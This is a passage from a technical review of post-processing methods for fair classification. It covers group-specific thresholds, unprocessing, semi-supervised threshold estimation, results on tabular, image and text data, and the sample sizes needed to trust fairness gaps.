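for every pair of groups. As r grows from zero, each group's point can move away from the shared one, back towards the best point on its own curve. In one example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a slack of 0.05 is enough to make the lottery unnecessary.

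The other error is to compare methods built on different models. If a new method uses gradient boosting and the post-processing baseline uses logistic regression, the new method may look better only because gradient boosting predicts better. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing". They take a model trained with a fairness method, keep its score, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, with no fairness constraint. This measures how accurate the underlying score is. Unprocessing hardly changes models trained without a fairness method, because their scores are roughly calibrated in each group and the same threshold is then best for every group.

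For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate on a validation set, paying no attention to fairness. They then set thresholds on that one score for every level of slack, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. These were the winning models with four racial groups:

| Prediction task | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
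|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting, no fairness method |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting, no fairness method |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting, with correlations removed from the data |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting, with a fairness constraint in training |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting, with correlations removed from the data |

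At every level of slack, no other model beat the winner with adjusted thresholds by more than the margin of error. Fairness methods can still be useful in training, since three of the five winning scores came from models that used one. Cruz and Hardt interpret this to mean that the methods helped by producing more accurate scores on which to set thresholds. Repeating the comparison with only gradient-boosting models gave the same pattern.

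Adjusting thresholds also took little computing time. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while one of the training methods took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary gradient boosting. With thresholds, an organisation can change how large a gap it allows without retraining the model.

When Cruz and Hardt used only two racial groups, the most accurate model's violation was already below 0.1 in four of the five census tasks and below 0.01 in two, so there was little left to correct. The results on medical spending varied widely because the dataset was much smaller, and they suggest that scores trained on so few records may be further from Bayes-optimal. They could test only methods with usable public code. They used only tabular data, on which gradient boosting is known to work very well, and left images and text to later work.

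### Later results on tables

Most later results on tabular data agree with Cruz and Hardt, though none comes from an experiment of the same size. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) used Adult, a common dataset of census records for predicting income. It tried 100 thresholds for each of two groups on a plain logistic regression and compared the best combinations with a method that trains for accuracy and fairness together. The thresholds gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and disparate impact, which compares the groups' acceptance rates. Choosing the best combinations on the test records favored the thresholds, though probably only slightly with 40,222 records.

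*Where to Intervene?* (2026) used a harder setting, in which models learn from artificial records generated with enough random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. This noise could easily make a score worse, but post-processing still gave the best balance of fairness and usefulness, and did so more reliably than changing the data or the training. Equalised odds post-processing and a method that changes decisions close to the threshold were both stable, but a version of equalised odds designed to preserve calibration gave erratic results.

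*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) offers a less direct comparison, because it adds a learned correction to a finished model's predictions instead of setting thresholds. The correction nearly matched adversarial training on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided German Credit and COMPAS. German Credit has only 1,000 records, from the 1970s, and coding problems make it impossible to recover a person's sex. COMPAS has serious measurement errors.

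*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports the clearest contrary result, also on Adult. With gender as the protected attribute, post-processing reached an accuracy of 80.3%, while a model trained with a fairness penalty reached 83.3%. The remaining gaps in error rates were almost the same, at 2.1 and 2.3 percentage points. The three-point difference in accuracy is substantial, but the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty produced a better score or made better use of an equally good one. To find out, one would have to unprocess the penalised model and then set thresholds on its score.

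In principle, a training method can match post-processing but not beat it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the best fair classifier for problems with more than two possible outcomes, where the classifier is not allowed to use a person's group in its decisions. They designed one training method and one post-processing method, and proved that both approach the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness as their estimates improve. The post-processing method has to estimate each person's probable group from the other features, so errors in that estimate add to errors in the score. On two datasets, one of census records and one of Brazilian exam results, combining the methods usually gave a result between those of each method alone.

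### Thresholds need fresh records

An organisation can set thresholds on records the model has not seen, a practical advantage that does not depend on Bayes-optimality. A flexible model may fit its training records perfectly. It then accepts every qualified person in those records, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and a fairness constraint applied during training has no gap to correct.

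*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. A training-time method from Fairlearn left no gap in true positive rates on the training data, but a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new data. Thresholds set on separate validation data left a gap of 1.1 points on new data. Both classifiers were 81% accurate.

Thresholds lose this advantage if an organisation sets them on the training records. Narla did so, following Fairlearn's documented examples, when testing ThresholdOptimizer under demographic parity. For a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics, the gap between the sexes in positive predictions grew from 23.5 to 36.3 percentage points. When Narla set the thresholds on held-out records instead, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. The first attempt failed because the random forest had classified every training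 record correctly. The exact figures are unreliable because the dataset has only 395 students. Narla tested no rival methods, so these results don't show whether another method would have done better.

### Images and text

For images, the best evidence also favours adjusting thresholds. Delaney and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as blond hair or earrings, with gender as the protected attribute. All the methods below used the same basic network and training procedure. The figures are averages over two sets of labels, those that depend on gender and those that annotators applied inconsistently.

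| Method | Gender-dependent labels: accuracy | True positive rate gap | Inconsistent labels: accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.7% | 26.4 points | 83.0% | 21.9 points |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 points | 82.5% | 29.1 points |
| Domain-independent training | 85.6% | 6.5 points | 82.3% | 17.2 points |
| Separate thresholds | 85.8% | 3.9 points | 82.1% | 2.4 points |

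The strongest rival was domain-independent training, which learns a separate classifier for each gender on top of shared features. Adjusting thresholds left a much smaller gap at about the same accuracy. However, Delaney and colleagues did more than adjust a finished model. They trained the network to predict gender as well as the labels, used the predicted gender to choose the threshold, and then merged both steps into one network. The buyer of a closed model would have to train a separate model to predict gender.

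*Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (2024) found that, under demographic parity, a post-processing method and a training method with the same fairness penalty gave similar trade-offs on CelebA and on a set of chest X-rays. Both methods used features that an already trained network had extracted from the images, so the experiment did not test retraining the whole network.

The results on text are weaker. Delaney and colleagues tested thresholds on hateful and toxic comments. On Twitter posts, with gender as the protected attribute, thresholds chosen for accuracy reduced the true positive rate gap from 21.4 to 8.5 points, while a training penalty aimed at equal opportunity reduced it only to 13.2. But thresholds were slightly less accurate, at 88.5% against 89.1%. On a second dataset, with religion as the protected attribute, a training penalty left a gap of 3.7 points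 at 85.5% accuracy, and one version of the thresholds did about as well, leaving 3.8 points at 85.0%. Using people's recorded groups instead of predicted ones did not reliably improve the results. Delaney and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the small number of hateful or toxic examples, which makes the rates hard to estimate.

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), researchers at Google built a classifier for toxic comments on the internal activations of PaLM 2, a language model. It wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims 2.24 times as often as harmless comments about Christians. Equal opportunity requires these rates to match, because a harmless comment is the favourable case here. A fairness penalty during training generally gave a better trade-off than post-processing, but the experiment did not test separate thresholds, which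 need group labels or a prediction of them. Because labels would not be available when the classifier was in use, the researchers instead used a second model that corrected the first one's predictions without knowing which group a comment concerned.

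## How can records without outcomes help to set the thresholds?

A lender that uses a labelled record to set its thresholds can't also use it to train the score. Jiang and Dobriban trained the score on 30% of the records, fitted the post-processing on 35% and tested on the other 35%. A lender also has to wait 18 to 24 months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, under the definition of default in the American credit data. Meanwhile it may receive thousands of new applications, which contain each applicant's features and perhaps their group, but no outcome.

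In 2019, Chzhen and colleagues showed how to use these unlabelled records for equal opportunity, even though a true positive rate is a share of the people who repay and nobody knows yet who in these records will. Their method learns the score from labelled records and sets the thresholds with unlabelled ones.

### Probabilities in place of outcomes

If 300 applicants have a calibrated score of 0.7, the lender can't tell which of them will repay, but it can expect 210 to do so. More generally, adding up the scores of any set of applicants with calibrated scores gives the expected number of repayers among them. This is enough to work out a true positive rate:

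$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1, Y=1 \mid G=g)}{P(Y=1 \mid G=g)} = \frac{E[R\,\hat{Y} \mid G=g]}{E[R \mid G=g]}$$

Here E[ · | G = g] is the average over group g, and Ŷ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The true positive rate is therefore the average of the probability times the decision, divided by the average probability.

The lender with two groups of 1,000 can serve as a check. It accepts everyone with a score of 0.7 or higher:

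| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, people accepted | 300 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.7 = 480 | 100 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.7 = 230 |
| Sum of scores, everyone | 620 | 420 |
| Ratio | 77.4% | 54.8% |

These are the same true positive rates as before, but calculated without outcomes. The same calculation with 1 − R in place of R gives false positive rates of 31.6% for group 1 and 12.1% for group 2. The identity holds for any rule that depends only on the score and the group, as long as the score is calibrated within each group. It can fail if the score is miscalibrated.

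### A formula for the two thresholds

Hardt and colleagues showed that the best fair rule can use thresholds on the Bayes-optimal score, but they gave no formula for the thresholds. Chzhen and colleagues later derived one for two groups, numbered 1 and 0.

They count a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad. Without a fairness constraint, the rule with the fewest mistakes accepts everyone whose probability of Y = 1 is at least 1/2. To include equal opportunity, they put a price, θ, on the gap in true positive rates (TPR) and minimise

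$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y) + \theta\,\big(\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0\big)$$

This can be minimised one applicant at a time. Suppose an applicant in group 1 has probability r. Accepting this person is a mistake with probability 1 − r and refusing is a mistake with probability r, so a yes lowers the expected number of mistakes by 2r − 1. It also raises the group's true positive rate, by an amount proportional to r/P(Y=1,G=1), and θ is the price of that increase. The yes is worthwhile if

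$$2r - 1 \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\, r}{P(Y=1,G=1)}$$

For group 0 the sign of θ is reversed. Solving for r gives the two thresholds:

$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2 - \dfrac{\theta}{P(Y=1,G=1)}}, \qquad t_0 = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\theta}{P(Y=1,G=0)}}$$

If θ is zero, both thresholds are 1/2. As θ rises, group 1's threshold goes up and group 0's comes down, so group 1's true positive rate falls and group 0's rises until the two are equal. The gap is then zero, and the total being minimised is just the share of mistakes. Any other rule that satisfies equal opportunity also has a gap of zero, so if it made fewer mistakes, its total would be lower. That is impossible because the thresholds already minimise the total. These thresholds are therefore the most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity.

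Suppose 30% of the population are in group 1 with Y = 1, 20% are in group 0 with Y = 1, and the rates meet at θ = 0.06. Then

$$t_1 = \frac{1}{2 - 0.06/0.3} = \frac{1}{1.8} \approx 0.556, \qquad t_0 = \frac{1}{2 + 0.06/0.2} = \frac{1}{2.3} \approx 0.435$$

The value of θ shows how many extra mistakes the last small step toward equal true positive rates adds. In a population of 1,000, group 0 has 200 people with Y = 1. Accepting someone in group 0 whose probability of Y = 1 is 0.435 adds 0.13 expected mistakes and raises the group's true positive rate by 0.217 percentage points, or 0.6 mistakes per point. Refusing someone in group 1 whose probability is 0.556 adds 0.11 expected mistakes and lowers that group's rate by 0.185 points, which is also 0.6 mistakes per point. If one group's adjustment added fewer mistakes per point, the lender could make fewer mistakes overall by moving that group's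 threshold further and the other's less. Group 0's threshold moves further from 1/2 because the group has fewer people with Y = 1, so each of them has more effect on its rate.

### From formula to algorithm

The formula contains three unknowns: the true probabilities, the two joint probabilities and θ. Chzhen and colleagues replace each with an estimate:

1. Fit a model on the labelled records that estimates the probability of Y = 1 from a person's features and group. This is the score, R.
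2. Compute the score for every unlabelled record. The sum of the scores in group g, divided by the number of unlabelled records in both groups together, estimates P(Y=1,G=g).
3. For each candidate θ between −2 and 2, compute the two thresholds, apply them to the unlabelled records, and estimate the gap:

$$\hat{\Delta}(\theta) = \left| \frac{\sum_{G_i=1} R_i\,\hat{Y}_i}{\sum_{G_i=1} R_i} - \frac{\sum_{G_i=0} R_i\,\hat{Y}_i}{\sum_{G_i=0} R_i} \right|$$

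4. Keep the θ with the smallest estimated gap.

Only the first step uses outcomes. The smallest estimated gap may not be exactly zero, because the group's rate jumps slightly each time a person crosses a threshold. Searching θ from −2 to 2 is always wide enough, and usually much wider than necessary. In the example with joint probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, any θ above 0.3 or below −0.2 would push one group's threshold above 1, so nobody in that group could qualify.

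The search is fast because θ is the only number to find. Raising θ can only lower group 1's true positive rate relative to group 0's, so a lender can repeatedly halve the range of θ and keep the half in which the gap between the two rates changes sign. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) suggest this kind of search for their group thresholds in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*.

### What the theorem guarantees

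Chzhen and colleagues prove that the method is consistent. As the numbers of labelled and unlabelled records both grow without limit, the expected gap in true positive rates goes to zero, and the expected error rate becomes no higher than that of the best classifier that satisfies equal opportunity. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- **Same population.** Both sets of records are independent random samples from one population, and the model that estimates the probabilities has not seen the unlabelled set.
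- **Accurate probabilities.** In each group, the average absolute error of the estimated probabilities goes to zero as the labelled sample grows. This is the most demanding assumption. Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and some kinds of random forest all satisfy it under suitable conditions.
- **No ties.** Neither the true nor the estimated probabilities have a value that a sizeable share of a group has in common.
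- **Some likely positives.** Each group includes people whose true probability is at least 1/2.
- **Averages away from zero.** The average estimated probability in each group may shrink as the samples grow, but only slowly, because the estimated gap divides by it.

Some of these assumptions are easy to satisfy. A lender can raise very low estimates to a small minimum, which keeps the averages away from zero, and can break ties between estimates by adding a little noise that shrinks as the samples grow. Ties in the true probabilities are harder to handle. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work of Chzhen and colleagues, doubted the assumption that there are none, because features in practice may take only finitely many values. The lender with five possible scores is an extreme case, and it needed a lottery to match the two groups' rates.

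Another reviewer regretted that the theorem describes only the limit and doesn't show how much each kind of record contributes. The proof, in the supplement, gives a partial answer. Write $e_g$ for the average absolute error of the estimated probabilities in group g, $m_g$ for the average estimated probability there, and N for the number of unlabelled records. Then

$$E[\text{gap}] \;\le\; \frac{2\,E[e_1]}{P(Y=1 \mid G=1)} + \frac{2\,E[e_0]}{P(Y=1 \mid G=0)} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_0)}\right]$$

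where C is a constant that depends on the relative sizes of the groups. More unlabelled records reduce only the last term, and a lender needs four times as many to halve it. The first two terms depend on the labelled records. If the estimated probabilities of the lender with two groups of 1,000 were off by 0.02 on average, these two terms would add up to 16 percentage points. The bound covers the worst case, where all the errors push in the most harmful direction, so the real gap would probably be much smaller. But no number of unlabelled records can lower that part of the bound.

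### Results on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and two smaller datasets, Arrhythmia (heart records) and Drug (a survey of drug use). They applied it to five kinds of model and compared it with Hardt and colleagues' 2016 method and two methods that act during training. Except on Adult, which comes with its own test set, they averaged the results over 30 random splits into training and test data. For each model, they considered only the settings that reached more than 90% of the best accuracy, then chose those with the smallest gap.

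Random forests gave the best results. Each cell shows the accuracy, followed by the true positive rate gap in percentage points:

| Dataset | No correction | 2016 method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 83%, 9 | 79%, 7 | 81%, 3 |
| COMPAS | 77%, 11 | 76%, 7 | 76%, 4 |
| Adult | 86%, 12 | 83%, 5 | 85%, 3 |
| German Credit | 78%, 9 | 76%, 6 | 77%, 2 |
| Drug | 86%, 29 | 82%, 9 | 83%, 4 |

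On every dataset, the 2019 method left a smaller gap than the 2016 method, at the same accuracy or better. The 2016 method did badly with some other models. With a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates the two outcomes with a flat boundary), it widened the gap on COMPAS from 15 to 21 points and lowered accuracy from 75% to 67%. This is surprising because the 2016 method should equalise the rates exactly on the data used to fit it. The paper does not specify whether the 2016 method used scores or yes-or-no answers, which can make a large difference, so the table is weak evidence that the newer thresholds are better in general. Chance alone can also produce a gap of a few points on a small test set, such as the 300 records in a 30% split of German Credit.

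The strongest competing method was a training method by Donini and others, which Chzhen and colleagues consider about as good as their own. On a nonlinear support vector machine, the new thresholds came within two points of it on every dataset, both in accuracy and in the gap. With a random forest, they were two to four points more accurate than the training method, largely because the forest was already the better predictor. As Cruz and Hardt later argued, a comparison across different models can't show which fairness method is better. But the training method can't easily be adapted to random forests, so the accuracy gain does show the practical value of a correction that works with whichever model predicts best.

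None of these experiments used unlabelled records. The datasets had none, and most were too small to split, so Chzhen and colleagues used the labelled records twice, first to fit the probabilities and then, ignoring the outcomes, to set θ. Their theorem doesn't cover this reuse. They argue informally that it is reasonable because the first step estimates the chance of each outcome given a person's features, while the second estimates how common those features are. Reusing the records carries some risk with flexible models, whose probabilities are often too extreme on the records used to train them.

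In a separate test, which appears in the published paper by Chzhen and colleagues and answers a reviewer's complaint about the submitted version, they did vary the number of unlabelled records. They kept the outcomes for a random tenth of each dataset, trained a random forest on that tenth, and added more and more of the remaining records without their outcomes:

| Unlabelled records per labelled record | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap |
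|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labelled records reused) | 68% | 7 points | 79% | 6 points |
| 1 | 68% | 7 points | 79% | 6 points |
| 2 | 68% | 7 points | 79% | 6 points |
| 4 | 70% | 6 points | 79% | 5 points |
| 8 | 71% | 5 points | 80% | 4 points |

The extra records made no visible difference until there were four for each labelled record. With eight, the gap fell by two points on both datasets. These figures are averages over 30 runs, so the improvement is probably real. But the gap varied by one or two points from run to run, and a lender that uses the method once might not notice any benefit. Outcomes still helped more than extra records did, and with the whole training set labelled, the same method reached 85% accuracy and a gap of 3 points on Adult.

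### When the group is missing

The extra records must still include the group attribute, because the method estimates a separate rate for each group. As with the 2016 method, the lender must also know each new applicant's group to apply the thresholds.

In their supplement, Chzhen and colleagues propose a version that doesn't use the group at decision time or need it in the unlabelled records. However, its formula averages each group's probabilities over everyone's features instead of over the group's own, so it is correct only if features are distributed in the same way in both groups. Suppose the score is the only feature of the lender's applicants and means the same thing in both groups. With a threshold of 0.7, the formula would give both groups a true positive rate of 68.3%, when the real rates are 77.4% and 54.8%. The reported results were still good. For example, the gap for a random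 forest on Adult fell from 11 points to 2, with accuracy unchanged at 84%. Chzhen and colleagues did not prove consistency for this version.

A later formula avoids the problem. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the best rule that sees only the features, x. It accepts a person if

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta}{2}\left(\frac{P(Y=1,G=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=1,G=1)} - \frac{P(Y=1,G=0 \mid x)}{P(Y=1,G=0)}\right)$$

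The threshold now depends on how likely a person with the applicant's features is to belong to each group, so there is no longer one threshold per group. With the earlier joint probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and θ kept at 0.06 for illustration, two applicants can get different decisions even if each has a 48% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. If the first has an 80% chance of being in group 1, given their features, the threshold is 0.524 and the lender refuses. If the second has an 80% chance of being in group 0, the threshold is 0.452 and the lender accepts. In both cases, the applicant may actually belong to the other group.

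This rule needs a model that predicts group membership as well as the outcome, so the labelled records must include the group. The lender can then estimate the gap on records that contain neither outcomes nor groups, because the formula uses only predictions from x and averages of those predictions.

### Other criteria and other costs

Zeng and colleagues obtained their rule from a general argument that covers several criteria. They observe that the gap in true positive rates, like the gaps in false positive and acceptance rates, is a weighted sum of the decisions. Finding the most accurate classifier with a limited gap is then the same kind of problem as finding the statistical test that detects the most real effects for a given rate of false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from 1933, solves that problem with a threshold. When the group is known, the resulting thresholds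 are:

| Criterion | Group 1 | Group 0 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta}{2P(G=1)}$ | $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta}{2P(G=0)}$ | 0.560 and 0.440 |
| Equal opportunity | $\frac{1}{2 - \theta/P(Y=1,G=1)}$ | $\frac{1}{2 + \theta/P(Y=1,G=0)}$ | 0.556 and 0.435 |
| Equal false positive rates | $\frac{P(Y=0,G=1) + \theta}{2P(Y=0,G=1) + \theta}$ | $\frac{P(Y=0,G=0) - \theta}{2P(Y=0,G=0) - \theta}$ | 0.565 and 0.444 |

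The last column uses θ = 0.06, two groups of equal size, and the same joint probabilities as before. In practice each criterion would need its own θ. Equalised odds uses two, one for each error rate.

The theory also applies when the lender tolerates some gap. The lender then picks the θ closest to zero that brings the gap within the tolerance. The lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the tolerated gap, so each further point the lender removes from the gap raises that error rate by at least as much as the point before.

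Mistakes can also have different costs. If c is the probability at which lending breaks even, the equal opportunity thresholds become

$$t_1 = \frac{c}{1 - \lambda/P(Y=1,G=1)}, \qquad t_0 = \frac{c}{1 + \lambda/P(Y=1,G=0)}$$

where λ is a price like θ, on a scale half as large. For the lender with two groups of 1,000, c is 0.6 and the joint probabilities are 0.31 and 0.21, with group 2 in the place of group 0. Setting λ to 0.042 gives thresholds of 0.694 and exactly 0.5. This matches the solution that the search found, with its lottery at 0.5. The price amounts to $840 per percentage point, because each loan at a score of 0.5 loses $100 on average and raises group 2's true positive rate by 0.119 points. It also explains why tolerating a gap of five points saved this lender about $4,200.

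An organisation that can retrain its model can reach the same rule by reweighting the training records. For a threshold of θ = 0.556, it gives each record in the group a weight of 0.444 if Y = 1 and 0.556 if Y = 0, then trains an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 1/2. But it must retrain for every θ it tries.

Some later work examines what can be learned from limited data. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) studies which method has the best worst-case performance, but only for demographic parity. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best trade-off that any classifier could reach, including the true positive rate gap under group thresholds. It uses soft labels, which record a probability instead of yes or no.

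Unlabelled records can also help when the population has changed since the lender collected its outcomes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers the case where base rates have changed but the distribution of features among repayers and defaulters in each group has not. Its method estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled records, corrects the predicted probabilities and resets the thresholds for demographic parity. A classifier that satisfied equalised odds before the change still does so without adjustment, because its true and false positive rates in each group stay the same.

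### More decisions, more groups and tied scores

The 2019 method handles two groups and a yes-or-no decision, and its guarantee excludes ties. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, removed these limits by making every decision partly random. Each possible decision a for a person with features x has an expected loss, ℓ(x,a), plus a price $\lambda_j$ for its contribution $c_j(x,a)$ to each constraint. The method chooses cheaper decisions more often:

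$$P(\hat{Y}=a \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\beta\big[\ell(x,a) + \textstyle\sum_j \lambda_j\, c_j(x,a)\big]\Big)$$

β controls how sharply the chances change with cost. With two possible decisions, the fixed threshold becomes a steep curve. In the earlier example, group 1 has a threshold of 0.556. If β is 50, a person in that group with a probability of 0.60 is accepted 98% of the time, one at the threshold half the time, and one with a probability of 0.50 less than 1% of the time. If the probabilities and prices are exact, this randomness adds at most 1.4 mistakes per 100 decisions. A larger β adds fewer mistakes but makes the prices harder to find.

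As in the 2019 method, the lender fits the probabilities on labelled records, then tunes the weights on the fairness constraints using records without outcomes, which may arrive one at a time. The method needs a tolerance above zero for each gap. The bound on how far the final rule exceeds that tolerance again includes the error in the estimated constraints. When the groups are known, this error is small for demographic parity, which doesn't involve outcomes. For equalised odds, the error depends on the estimated probabilities, so more unlabelled records can't remove it.

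A bank could also set constraints unrelated to fairness, such as limits on how often the model declines to decide and passes the case to a person, or on how many decisions change when a new model replaces an old one. It can combine these limits with a fairness criterion, as long as some rule satisfies them all.

### Unlabelled records during training

Other semi-supervised methods use unlabelled records to train the model itself. In pseudo-labelling, for example, a first model predicts the missing outcomes, and a second model trains on both the real and predicted outcomes, with a fairness penalty if required. This may produce a better score, but it doesn't help an organisation that can't retrain its model.

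Predicted labels can also distort the gap that the penalty is meant to reduce. Suppose the lender with two groups of 1,000 counts everyone with a score of 0.5 or higher as a repayer and everyone else as a defaulter. Group 1 then has 800 predicted repayers, of whom 600 (75%) pass a threshold of 0.7. Group 2 has 500, of whom 300 (60%) pass. This 15-point gap understates the true gap of about 23 points because rounding treats a person with a 50% chance of repaying as a certain repayer and one with a 30% chance as a certain defaulter. A training method can avoid this by using the probabilities themselves as labels.

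## How reliable are the thresholds when labels, groups or group records are scarce?

An organisation has to estimate true positive rates from a limited number of people, and only a group's qualified members count towards its rate. The first invented bank had 50 repayers in group b. If its threshold of 0.5 accepts 80% of them, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

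and the 95% interval is about ±11 percentage points. Group a's rate, also 80%, comes from 100 repayers and has an interval of about ±8 points. For the gap between the two groups, the errors combine to about ±14 points. The bank's thresholds closed the gap exactly among its 250 applicants, but they could easily leave a gap of ten points among future ones. Halving these intervals would take four times as many repayers.

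No sample can prove that two rates are exactly equal, and often the rates in a sample cannot even match. If one group has two qualified people and the other has three, the possible rates are 0%, 50% and 100% in one and 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% in the other. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, use this example to argue for a more modest test, which asks whether the gap is at least some chosen size, α. They flag a classifier if the gap in the sample is larger than α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test clears a classifier that has no gap and flags one whose gap is α or more, provided that the number of labelled records satisfies

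$$n > \frac{16 \log(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2 \, \min_{y,g} P(Y=y, G=g)}$$

The "gap" here is the larger of the two differences between groups, in true positive rates and in false positive rates, because the criterion is equalised odds. The minimum in the denominator is the share of the population in the rarest combination of outcome and group. For the lender with two groups of 1,000, the rarest combination is defaulters in group 1, who make up 19% of the population. The lender would need about 54,000 records to detect a gap of ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving the gap to be detected, α, quadruples this number, and halving the rarest share doubles it.

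The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every classifier and every population. For true positive rates near 80%, the usual normal approximation suggests about 2,000 records would be enough to test the true positive rate gap alone. But small gaps need large samples whichever calculation is used. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a population in which the smaller group made up 20%, 20% of each group had Y = 1, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. Estimating that five-point gap to within one point, with 95% probability, took at least 96,000 labelled records.

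Many audits have few positive cases in each group. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true positive rates by race used 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. The paper also ran identical models under different numerical settings to see whether the pass-or-fail fairness verdicts changed. Six of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval included the five-point limit changed, while none of the other 43 verdicts did.

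### Leaving a margin for error

An organisation can allow for sampling error when it sets the thresholds. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, sort the scores of the qualified people within each group and take pairs of scores, one from each group, as possible thresholds. For each pair, they bound the probability that the real gap exceeds a tolerance α. They keep the pairs whose bound is at most δ, then choose the one with the lowest estimated error rate.

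The calculation uses only the position of each threshold in its list. If a threshold is the tenth-lowest score among 50 qualified people, about 80% of future qualified people will score above it, and the uncertainty about that share is the same whatever the scores look like. The method therefore needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It does need a minimum number of qualified people in each group:

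$$n \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For a tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 72 qualified people per group. That number guarantees only that at least one pair of thresholds will pass. The pair in the proof is the highest score in each group's list, and a lender that used it would accept almost nobody. A lender with true positive rates near 80% would need about 490 per group to guarantee the same tolerance, by the normal approximation.

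Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues that sets group thresholds without such a margin. With 1,000 simulated records and a tolerance of eight points, FairBayes left an average gap of 11.7 points, and in the worst 5% of runs the gap was at least 26.5. FaiREE's gap averaged 2.8 points and stayed below 7.3 in 95% of runs, but its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 66.3% for FairBayes. The margin reduced accuracy much less on the larger Adult dataset, where FaiREE reached 84.5% and FairBayes 84.7% with a tolerance of seven points. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) proposes a method that also includes a margin, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records.

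### When a few people determine the result

Very small groups can make a useful correction look harmful. Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, with two or three models in each. Under demographic parity, the tool narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the initial gap was above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the initial gap was below five.

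Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from COMPAS and from Folktables, a set of census records. Both have several racial groups, and Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small they were. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%, so it will nearly always be at one extreme. Narla then repeated the measurement without groups of fewer than 30 test records. The gaps before and after the correction, in percentage points, were:

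| Dataset and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Folktables, random forest | 29.0 → 19.3 | 27.6 → 17.7 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

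The gaps of 71.4 and 57.1 points are five sevenths and four sevenths, so they probably come from comparing the seven Asian defendants with the one Native American defendant. Without the smallest groups, the correction narrowed the gap in all six cases, and the overall count rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. Error rates are just as sensitive to the smallest groups. For gradient boosting on COMPAS, the equalised odds gap before correction was 100 points with every group included and 29.6 without the smallest ones.

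The remaining failure was the random forest that predicted students' results, whose thresholds worked once Narla set them on held-out records. The same change also worked for a random forest on medical survey data, which had likewise fitted its training records almost perfectly. With thresholds set on the training records, its gap grew from 8.9 to 25.3 points, but with held-out records it fell from 8.6 to 3.7. However, for logistic regression and gradient boosting, which overfitted less, held-out records gave smaller improvements than training records did on both datasets.

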